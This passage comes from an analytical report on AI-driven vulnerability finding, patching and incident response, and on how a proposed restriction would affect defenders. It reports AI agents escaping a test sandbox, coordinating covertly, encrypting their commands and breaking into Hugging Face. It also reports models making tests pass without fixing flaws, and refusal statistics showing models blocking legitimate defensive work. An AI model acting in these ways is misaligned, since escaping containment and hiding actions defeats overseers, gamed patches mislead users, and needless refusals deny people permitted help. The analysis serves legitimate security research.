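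Valid findings are not always serious, as the curl project's experience shows. In May 2026, Stenberg received a Mythos scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing and that Mythos had not done noticeably better on curl than earlier AI tools.

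The pattern repeated on a larger scale in November, when OSS Scanner sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg gave the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, close to the validity rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. An estimate that counted every valid finding as a prevented break-in would be far too high for curl.

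Vulnerabilities are also unusually hard to find in curl. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as even a minor vulnerability. Stenberg expects projects that have never used an AI scanner to find large numbers of flaws when they first run one.

### What the reports cost maintainers

Someone has to spend time on every vulnerability report, even a false one, and much of that time was wasted in the early days of AI-written reports. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a report about a nonexistent function, with an invented crash and debugging session as evidence. Curl had been paying outsiders who found vulnerabilities, which also encouraged people to submit whatever a chatbot produced. It stopped the payments on 1 February 2026.

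Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. AI had played a part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October, and most were accurate. They often included a good proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's work. But they were far too long, and AI was still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

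Accurate reports are harder to handle than invented ones, because somebody has to work through them. Stenberg estimates that each takes hours to days. At three hours each, the 45 reports from OSS Scanner would have taken the curl team 135 hours, or 27 hours for each minor vulnerability it confirmed, though the team also learned of 36 bugs. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described curl's main maintainers as close to their limit. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of the reports it receives fall below high severity. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

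The forgone-benefit formula should therefore count each finding's value minus the labour of checking it. For a trivial flaw in a project with overworked maintainers, the result can be negative. Version B would spare maintainers some reports of such flaws, but only if the people who send them could not switch to another model. It would also stop maintainers from running the same search themselves before a release, when a flaw is easiest to deal with.

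### Whether finding a flaw protects anyone

If no attacker would ever have discovered a serious flaw, a maintainer who finds and repairs it protects nobody and may even do harm, because the patch can show attackers where to look.

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) that removing flaws usually does little to stop attackers from finding others. The argument depends on how many flaws a program contains. If all of them are equally easy to find and defenders remove 50 out of 100, an attacker's next discovery has a one in two chance of being a flaw already removed. If defenders remove 50 out of 10,000, the chance is one in 200, and the attacker will almost certainly find a flaw that still works.

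Rescorla used public records of vulnerabilities in four operating systems to test whether the supply of flaws was running out. If it were, discoveries should have slowed over time, but the records showed no clear slowdown. In a wider set of 1,391 vulnerabilities, the most optimistic estimate was that half of any year's flaws would still be undiscovered after two and a half years. Rescorla concluded that the supply is practically endless over a product's lifetime, so an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaws as a well-meaning researcher. If so, publishing fixes mostly helps attackers, because many users install them late or never.

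Andy Ozment replied the following year in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, objecting that the records were incomplete, that their dates could be months out, and that they did not account for how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. Ozment built a cleaner data set for a single release of the operating system OpenBSD, and two of the statistical models that fitted it indicated that the supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking. Other models might have fitted as well, so Ozment called the result inconclusive. A larger study by Ozment and Stuart Schechter in 2006 found that the decline started later and was slower, but confirmed that discoveries in the old code were falling.

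The objection about effort applies even more strongly today. Mozilla's jump from at most 27 flaws to 271 came with a much stronger model, so it is not evidence that Firefox's supply of flaws is endless. An empty result doesn't prove that a supply has run out, either. In August 2026, Stenberg announced that neither Mythos nor Codex Security could find anything more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's scanner found six new vulnerabilities within days. Fort was writing on the site of AISLE, which sells a competing product, but Stenberg's own account, *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), supports the general picture. It credits the firm with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else has ever found.

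The kind of flaw found in curl has changed. Mythos found no memory errors in May, and none of the 45 reports in November led to anything above low severity. Curl may have an almost endless supply of trivial flaws but fewer and fewer serious ones. If so, Rescorla's argument would hold only for the trivial flaws, and removing serious ones would leave attackers with fewer to find.

### How often two people find the same flaw

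The other half of the dispute is about rediscovery, when two people independently find the same flaw. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Nobody reported it for about three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within a few days of each other.

To measure how often this happens, Herr and colleagues collected records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and calculated the share that at least two separate parties had reported. If separate parties reported the same flaw in a set of ten, and no other flaw was reported more than once, the rate is 10%, no matter how many times that flaw was reported. The table compares their results with the earlier estimates they reviewed.

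| Estimate | Software | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft products | Just under 8% |
| Finifter and colleagues, 2013 | Chrome | 4.6% |
| RAND, 2017 | A private collection of secret flaws | 5.76% within a year |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | OpenSSL | 3.4% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Android | 21.9% |

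Herr and colleagues found a rate of 12.7% across all four products. They had published somewhat higher rates for the two browsers a few months earlier, but some of the duplicates in Chrome's records were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's own fuzzing system. The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates.

None of these studies directly measures how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders, because attackers don't report what they find. Counts of duplicate reports probably miss many rediscoveries, since hardly anyone reports a flaw once a fix is public. But researchers who compete for the same rewards with similar tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than they find the same flaws as a foreign intelligence service.

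The study by the research organisation RAND is closer to the right comparison, because it measured how often the public discovered flaws that somebody was keeping secret. Flashpoint noted in a commentary that the secret flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. But even if only 5.76% of them became public each year, about a quarter would be public after five years.

Whether a given rediscovery rate justifies the search depends on how much damage attackers can do once a published fix reveals the flaw. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers would do $1,000,000 of damage with a secret flaw, while publishing the fix leads to $80,000 of damage on machines that people are slow to update. Finding the flaw then reduces expected damage if the chance that attackers would have discovered it is above 8%. RAND's one-year rate is below that threshold, and the Android rate is well above it. The threshold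 is much lower for software that updates itself, as most browsers do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, to estimate how hard flaws are to find. It concluded that finding and patching flaws makes attackers' searches harder.

These rates all predate the current AI scanners, which have probably made rediscovery more common. Stenberg attributes some of curl's duplicate reports to people running the same tools, and believes that others would soon have found the 45 problems OSS Scanner reported. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case, according to VulnCheck, AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

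Anthropic records a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of Claude's own findings, and it uses other labels for flaws that outsiders already knew about. Garrity also reads the sharp rise in duplicates on Anthropic's dashboard as a sign that other people are getting to the flaws first, but these definitions do not support that reading.

A higher rediscovery rate raises the forgone benefit by making each serious finding more valuable, because an attacker is more likely to find the same flaw. It also offsets some of the loss, because another defender may find the flaw with a different tool. This offset would be much smaller if every leading company adopted version B, because most defenders could not keep searching, while attackers who ignore the rules would.

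Attackers have so far made little visible use of the flaws that Claude found. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities and knows of attacks that used only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the programme were working well and maintainers were repairing flaws before anyone attacked them. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need to know what happened to similar flaws that nobody reported.

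The loss from version B would also vary by project. Researchers scan curl every day with many different tools, so losing one model would make little difference. A small library that nobody has scanned would lose more, since the first person to try even an ordinary model on it could be an attacker.

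## Writing, testing and shipping patches

A flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix. AI speeds up much of the work of writing, testing and shipping that fix. Version B of the rule would still allow most of this help, because fixing known flaws is ordinary programming. The main exception is testing, since developers often have to attack a patch to find out whether it works.

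### From report to protected user

Suppose the maintainer of the image library receives a report about its old decoder, with an attached file that specifies 16 colours but contains 5,000. She opens the file in the current version and the program crashes, which confirms the flaw. Finding the cause takes longer, because the extra colours overwrite memory that another part of the program uses later. The crash may happen far from the mistake, so she has to trace it back to the line that copies the colours.

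Her fix makes the decoder stop copying once the reserved memory is full. She tests it by opening the malicious file again, then opens a few hundred ordinary images to check that they still load. A colleague reviews the change, and they release a new version. Photo app makers then have to build that version into their products, and users have to install the update.

The table shows where AI can help. The last column extends Anthropic's July categories by inference.

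| Step | What AI can do | What people still do | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Run the attached file and record the crash | Judge whether the flaw matters | Allowed if the report includes a proof of concept, otherwise blocked |
| Locate the cause | Trace the crash to the faulty line | Check the explanation | Allowed |
| Write the fix | Draft one or more versions | Choose a design that suits the project | Allowed |
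| Test | Run existing tests, write new malicious files | Decide which behaviour must stay the same | New malicious files blocked |
| Review | Point out mistakes | Approve the change | Allowed |
| Release | Draft the release notes | Choose the date and publish | Allowed |
| Install | Try the update on a copy of the system | Accept the downtime and the risk | Allowed |

AI saves the most time in the first four steps. The later steps depend more on people, because someone has to take responsibility for a change that may reach millions of machines. Even Anthropic's free scanning service requires maintainers to verify the reports and the fixes (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source*).

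### Testing a fix means attacking it

A patch can pass the obvious test and still leave part of the flaw unfixed. Suppose the old image format also allows animations, in which every frame has its own list of colours. A careless patch might limit the length of the main list but not the lists in the frames. The file from the report would no longer crash the program, so the flaw would look fixed. The maintainer would discover the mistake only by making a second malicious file, with too many colours in a frame's list.

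An attacker trying to get round the patch would ask a model for the same file, so Version B would let the model write the patch but stop it from running one of the best checks on its own work. Anthropic says the same improvements made Mythos Preview much better at both patching and exploiting flaws. A company that wants to offer only patching therefore has to filter the model's output, and the filter will block some tests. When Anthropic raised the possibility of live blocking, it said this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", according to SC Media.

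AI-written patches need this kind of testing. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. Both models had the looser safeguards for vetted users. Software makers had disclosed all six flaws between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else about the program's behavior.

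Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added a check that made the test pass without fixing the cause. Sometimes they also changed the program's behaviour. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching is currently more likely to alter a program, add a new vulnerability or hide an existing one than to fix a known one.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for everyday flaws. The researchers chose cases whose official patches touched several files, functions or code paths, while many fixes take a line or two. Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, a second, slightly different attack would expose the kind of failures the researchers describe, so the study strengthens the case for letting a model that writes a patch also try to break it.

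Developers could do some of the lost testing without AI. A fuzzer can produce thousands of malformed images overnight, and one of them may well have a frame with the surplus colours. Fuzzing would help much less with flaws that don't cause a crash, such as the one in the online shop. Weaker models could also do some of the testing, but in Anthropic's tests Opus 5 fell furthest behind Mythos 5.1 at writing exploits.

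### Systems that patch on their own

The US defence research agency DARPA tested automatic patching in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find, confirm and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, and patched 43.

All seven teams published their code, but outsiders could hardly use it because each system depended on cloud infrastructure that existed only for the contest. Researchers later built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary machines and moved the winning entry, Atlantis, onto it. Atlantis then found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, including three of high severity.

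Google has turned a similar idea into a product, CodeMender, which started as a research project in October 2025. It combined Gemini models with tools that analyse code before and while it runs. It traced each flaw to its cause, wrote a patch and checked that the patch broke nothing else. It could also rewrite old code to remove a whole class of flaws in advance. Under human supervision, it contributed 72 security fixes to major open-source projects, according to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026).

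The commercial version, which Google released as a preview in July 2026, relies on proof-of-concept exploits to test whether a suspected flaw is real. It writes the exploits and runs them in an isolated environment that the customer controls. A second model then checks that the proposed fix follows the customer's rules and leaves the program's main functions intact, and the customer's developers review the result. Google restricts the version with its specialised security model to governments and trusted partners. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* that Google added further controls on the agents in November.

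If Google adopted version B without exceptions, CodeMender could no longer confirm flaws as it does now. Google could avoid this by exempting CodeMender and keeping the exploits inside the isolated environment. Developers who build their own patching tools on a general-purpose model would lose more, because they would have no such exemption.

Google also uses AI agents to scan every change to its own code before deploying it on its infrastructure, as described in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026). A flaw caught at that point needs no disclosure or update, because the flawed code never reaches users. Google could keep doing this with its own models under any version of the rule. Version B would prevent a smaller company from doing the same with a public model, because it blocks requests to find unknown flaws.

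### The backlog in open-source projects

Maintainers are patching far more slowly than AI is finding flaws. Anthropic's dashboard gave these totals for the open-source findings it had reported:

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high-severity and critical flaws. Such flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the reports that had been waiting longest.

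Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy allows before publication, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle security reports were already overloaded. The 90-day window explains less now, because by late August it had closed for everything Anthropic reported before the May count. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have patched only about 40% of them, though some of the reports later turned out to be duplicates.

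The counts are also uncertain. In early September the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but Garrity found only 202 marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public record of individual findings. Those 202 fixes were spread over 113 projects. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. Anthropic had also updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so some entries may have been out of date.

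According to the dashboard, maintainers patched 324 findings between May and September and another 208 by November, a little over 20 a week in both periods. The number of reports grew by about 150 a week. At that rate of patching, the 4,458 findings without a known patch in November would take almost four years to clear. The real number of unpatched flaws is lower, because maintainers fix some quietly and decide that other reported bugs aren't worth fixing. But by Anthropic's count, maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of the reports, or 29%.

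Users may still be at risk after the dashboard lists a flaw as patched. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and notes that this does not guarantee many people have installed it.

### Companies that fix their own code

Companies have patched their own software much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. That is 30 times the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that companies can assign paid staff to their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with an outside reporter.

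The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic did not say how severe the 2,100 flaws were or how many customers took part. Other companies were also patching more. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and the software company Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

At the time, Claude Security ran on Opus 4.7, a public model. Blocked hacking requests to the Fable series go to Opus 4.8, which is newer. If version B did the same, these customers would lose only what the newest models add, because they would still have a newer model than the one that produced their 2,100 patches. If the rule also covered Opus 4.8, they would lose much more, because the tool has to find a flaw before it can propose a fix.

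### If patching is the bottleneck

Given the backlog, one could object that lost discoveries matter little. If thousands of reported flaws are waiting for a patch, one more report changes nothing, and until the queue was empty, defenders would lose little from a rule that blocked discovery. Anthropic's own account supports this. It said in May that progress on security is no longer limited by finding flaws, but by verifying, disclosing and patching them.

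The objection is weaker if maintainers patch the worst flaws first. Suppose a maintainer can fix five flaws a month, and one flaw in twenty is critical. If a scan finds 20 flaws, she fixes the critical one and four lesser ones, but if it finds 100, she can fix five critical ones in the same time. This works only if she can tell which flaws are critical, and Claude's inflated severity ratings make that harder.

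Attackers can keep searching for flaws however long the queue is. In a comment on Anthropic's unreported findings, VulnCheck asked how many of them attackers would discover and exploit before Anthropic reported them. A rule that reduced defenders' discoveries would leave the same flaws in the software, and fewer defenders would know about them.

Another reply is that AI also speeds up patching, so a restriction would make the bottleneck worse. This is a strong argument against version A, which would also block help with fixes. Version B would still let a model explain a reported flaw and draft a patch, so the extra delay would come mainly from testing. AI companies can also pay for more of the work that people would still have to do. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI promised $10 million in credits for its models and sought teams with a record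 of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

The objection is therefore strongest for bulk scans of volunteer projects. Even there, it will weaken if AI makes checking and testing take less work, so a rule that did those projects little harm this year could harm them more later.

### Attacks built from published patches

Releasing a patch also creates a risk. Anyone who compares the image library before and after the update will see a new line that limits how many colours the decoder copies, and can work out what happened without it. An attacker can then target everyone who has not yet updated. In open-source projects, the change is usually public from the day the maintainers make it, even if the reporter waits to publish details, as Anthropic normally does for about 45 days after a patch.

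Attackers have now automated the comparison. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, drafted an exploit for any likely flaw and ran it with no human involved. The same server held data from victims, many apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

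Users may have little time to patch. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers, before the flaws were public. Within a day of disclosure, researchers and the security company Huntress had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a mass campaign hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits built with help from language models. In one break-in, the attackers gained administrator rights over the victim's whole network within minutes.

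Slow installation leaves more customers exposed when attackers build exploits faster. Suppose a product has 10,000 business customers. Half install a patch within a day, another 4,000 take up to a month, and 1,000 never install it. If attackers need a month to build an exploit, 1,000 customers are still exposed when it is ready, but if they need only a day, 5,000 are.

Defenders can also use exploits during this period. A security company can run one against its clients' servers to learn which are still vulnerable, or to check that its alarms detect the attack. Under version B, even a vetted company would have to write the exploit by hand or with a weaker model. Attackers would lose little, since Fable 5.2 already refuses to write exploits for unvetted users, and exploit_agent also used locally hosted models, on which no company can enforce its rules.

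Old patches can also lead defenders to new flaws. While searching GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, Claude found nothing useful by fuzzing or reading the code. It then read the project's change history and found an earlier security fix, which Anthropic says led it to a vulnerability that the maintainers have since patched. Version B would block this kind of search because the goal is to find an unknown flaw.

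### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification can remove some flaws before anyone has to rush to install a patch. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. A fuzzer might test an image decoder on ten million strange files without a crash, and the next file could still crash it. A proof could show that the decoder never writes past its reserved memory, whatever the file contains.

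Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

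The researchers started with existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. They restated the expected result of each test, that nothing crashes, as a mathematical claim about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of each claim, which a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense in such a task, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

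The finished proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reported that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. No one could review that much text, but no one needs to if the checker is sound and the original claim is right. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

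The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs with inputs under 64 megabytes, and only to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. It does not cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach. If Claude had to patch a bug before completing a proof, users benefit only once they run the patched version.

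Researchers have begun to extend the method to x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. They combined leading AI models with guidance from human experts.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right property and modelling the program correctly. The online shop could prove that its website never crashes and still show customers each other's orders, because the proof didn't cover who can see which orders.

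Attackers gain little from a successful proof, which mainly shows where an attack will fail, but a failed proof may point them to a real flaw. Anthropic is publishing the claims it could not prove along with some of the finished proofs. Attackers could use the unproven claims as a list of places to look, though a claim may also be unproven because the proof was too hard.

Version B would probably allow the proof-writing, which resembles secure coding. If a proof failed, though, developers might lose the model's help in working out why, because that would mean looking for an unknown flaw. The work also involves compiled programs, and Fable 5.1's rules already barred ordinary users from scanning those for vulnerabilities.

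## Analysing malware, logs and live attacks

When attackers get in before a patch arrives, someone has to find out how they did it, what they took and whether they are still there. Security teams call this incident response. AI suits this work because much of it is reading. Anthropic's list from July 2026 classes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign, so in theory version B would still allow all of it. But that same month, two of Anthropic's models refused a large part of this work at a company investigating a break-in.

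### What analysts use AI for

Suppose a thief has discovered that the online shop lacks an ownership check. The shop's monitoring software raises hundreds of alerts a day, nearly all of them for harmless events such as a customer mistyping a password. One alert is for a single account that opened 9,000 order pages overnight. A tired analyst might scroll past it, but a model that reads every alert can move it to the top of the list. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar system, in which language models sort the company's security data to separate real signals from everyday noise.

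The analyst then finds an unfamiliar program on the shop's server, so the thief must have had a second way in. The program's author has scrambled the code to make it hard to read. A model can unscramble the code, explain each part and list the internet addresses the program contacts.

To work out when each event happened, she has to combine the logs of the web server, the database and the login system, which each use a different format. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* describes a course that teaches investigators to question such data in ordinary language instead of writing a separate program for each format. The finished timeline might show that the thief created the account at 02:10, opened the first stranger's order at 02:14 and installed the program at 03:40.

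Finally, she writes a detection rule, which tells the monitoring software what to look for. Her rule might raise an alarm when one account opens more than 20 different orders in a minute. She can test it on last month's logs, where it should flag the thief's account but not those of ordinary customers.

The last column of the table extends Anthropic's July categories by inference.

| Task | What the model has to read | Version B |
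|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Short records of unusual events | Allowed, with few interruptions |
| Taking malware apart | The malicious program itself | Allowed on paper, but likely to set off the classifier |
| Rebuilding a timeline | Logs that contain the attacker's commands | Allowed on paper, but likely to set off the classifier if the logs contain attack code |
| Writing detection rules | A description or sample of the attack | Allowed, but new attack samples for testing the rule blocked |

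### Evidence that looks like an attack

An analyst who wants a model to explain what a scrambled program does has to give it the code. The program's author could send the same code and ask the same question to find out how easily a defender would understand it. According to an opinion piece in SC Media, real incident data consists of material a provider may block, including malware, exploit code, suspicious commands and stolen credentials.

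Explaining a past attack gives little help to the person who carried it out. It could help another criminal who has obtained the same malware and wants to reuse it. But it offers an attacker much less than a new exploit would, which is presumably why Anthropic put it in the benign category.

Even writing about an attack can trigger a block. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Fable 5 would not proofread that article and required a switch to a weaker model. The article discusses a break-in but contains no attack code.

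### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The company fought them off before it knew they were OpenAI's.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the classifiers it uses for the public, to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could download software packages through a storage service called Artifactory, but nothing else.

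According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model the company never meant to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running here with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. The agents had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory since May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack over several days.

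On 8 July, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then searched Hugging Face for the solutions to their test. One agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On 11 July, another agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their own private files, including passwords, when they processed it. A second flaw let the agents run commands on those servers. Within 13 hours, they had gone from one compromised process to administrator access on several groups of machines.

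The damage was limited. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, according to Hugging Face's summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An investigator told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud system used a setting that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

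Hugging Face's AI-assisted alert system detected the intrusion by connecting several weak signals. But it did not rate the result as urgent enough, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT firm noze. Hugging Face has since changed the system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

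### Reading 17,600 actions

After the attack, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. Its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters over four and a half days. noze counts 7,677 actions on 11 July alone. Most of the actions had failed, which made the few that mattered hard to find.

Many of the agents' commands were also unreadable, because the agents had split them into pieces and encrypted them. Hugging Face deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that turned up after decoding. Hugging Face needed the complete list, because an attacker could get back in with any password or key left unchanged.

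Hugging Face said that AI agents let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. That estimate is plausible, since an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each of the 17,600 actions would need about 147 hours, or 18 working days, before decoding anything. Five analysts would need almost four days.

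This is a rough estimate by the people who did the work. Measuring the gain properly would require giving the same logs to a second team without AI and comparing the teams' speed and mistakes. Hugging Face gave no error rate for its analysis, and a fast timeline that wrongly cleared a compromised machine could do more harm than a slow one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists AI-assisted timeline reconstruction among the measures that worked, but it draws on the same incident, so it is not separate evidence of the gain.

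### Which models refused

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests because they contained large amounts of real attack material. The first announcement did not name those models, but the later report named two of Anthropic's, Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Forlini quotes the report as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

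The Fable model must have been Fable 5, the only version then open to the public. Its fallback for hacking requests was an Opus model, but Hugging Face found that Opus also refused much of the work. Falling back to a weaker model helps little if the same material triggers that model's filter.

Hugging Face's work was benign by Anthropic's own list, so the classifiers blocked something the written rule allowed. Because public access to Fable 5 was close to version B that summer, the block is the most direct evidence of how version B would affect a defender during an attack.

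It is less clear how long the refusals delayed the team. Hugging Face published its first findings three days after cutting the agents off, so any delay after that point was at most a few days. If the team began its log analysis only after the cut-off, the refusals did not prolong the break-in. Switching to its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company, a benefit unrelated to the refusals.

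Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its complaints to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Fortune that a team responding to an attack cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded that American companies should not restrict tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

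The case only partly supports Sacks. The safeguards hindered the defenders, but the attacker faced none because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A criminal with an ordinary account would have faced those safeguards, although one using an open-weight model would not.

### Whether vetted access would have helped

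OpenAI and Anthropic already offered vetted access to some defenders before the attack, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, only afterwards. Hugging Face's announcement does not mention applying to either company beforehand. The company advises other defenders to have a model ready on their own machines rather than to seek approval.

Applying for vetted access during the attack would probably have been too slow. Anthropic currently aims to answer within seven business days, so an application sent on Monday 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut the agents off, might not have received an answer until 22 July, six days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Vetted access helps with incident response mainly if a company gets it before an incident, when applying may not seem worth the effort.

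### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) gives a better idea of how common such refusals are than one company's experience can. It counted refusals in 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests therefore came from people with a legitimate reason to ask.

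The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tested three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%. The overall rate was 12.2%, but it varied widely by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
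| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times as often as other requests (11.2%). But the percentages imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word, and that those requests accounted for only about an eighth of all refusals, so the vocabulary does not explain most of them.

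A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused and one answered request, a program that used only the offensive words and any claims of authorisation identified the refused one 57% of the time, little better than chance. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning did so 83% of the time. The models seem to have reacted to requests that resembled harmful ones overall, not just to particular words, and a defender's questions about an attack will often resemble harmful requests.

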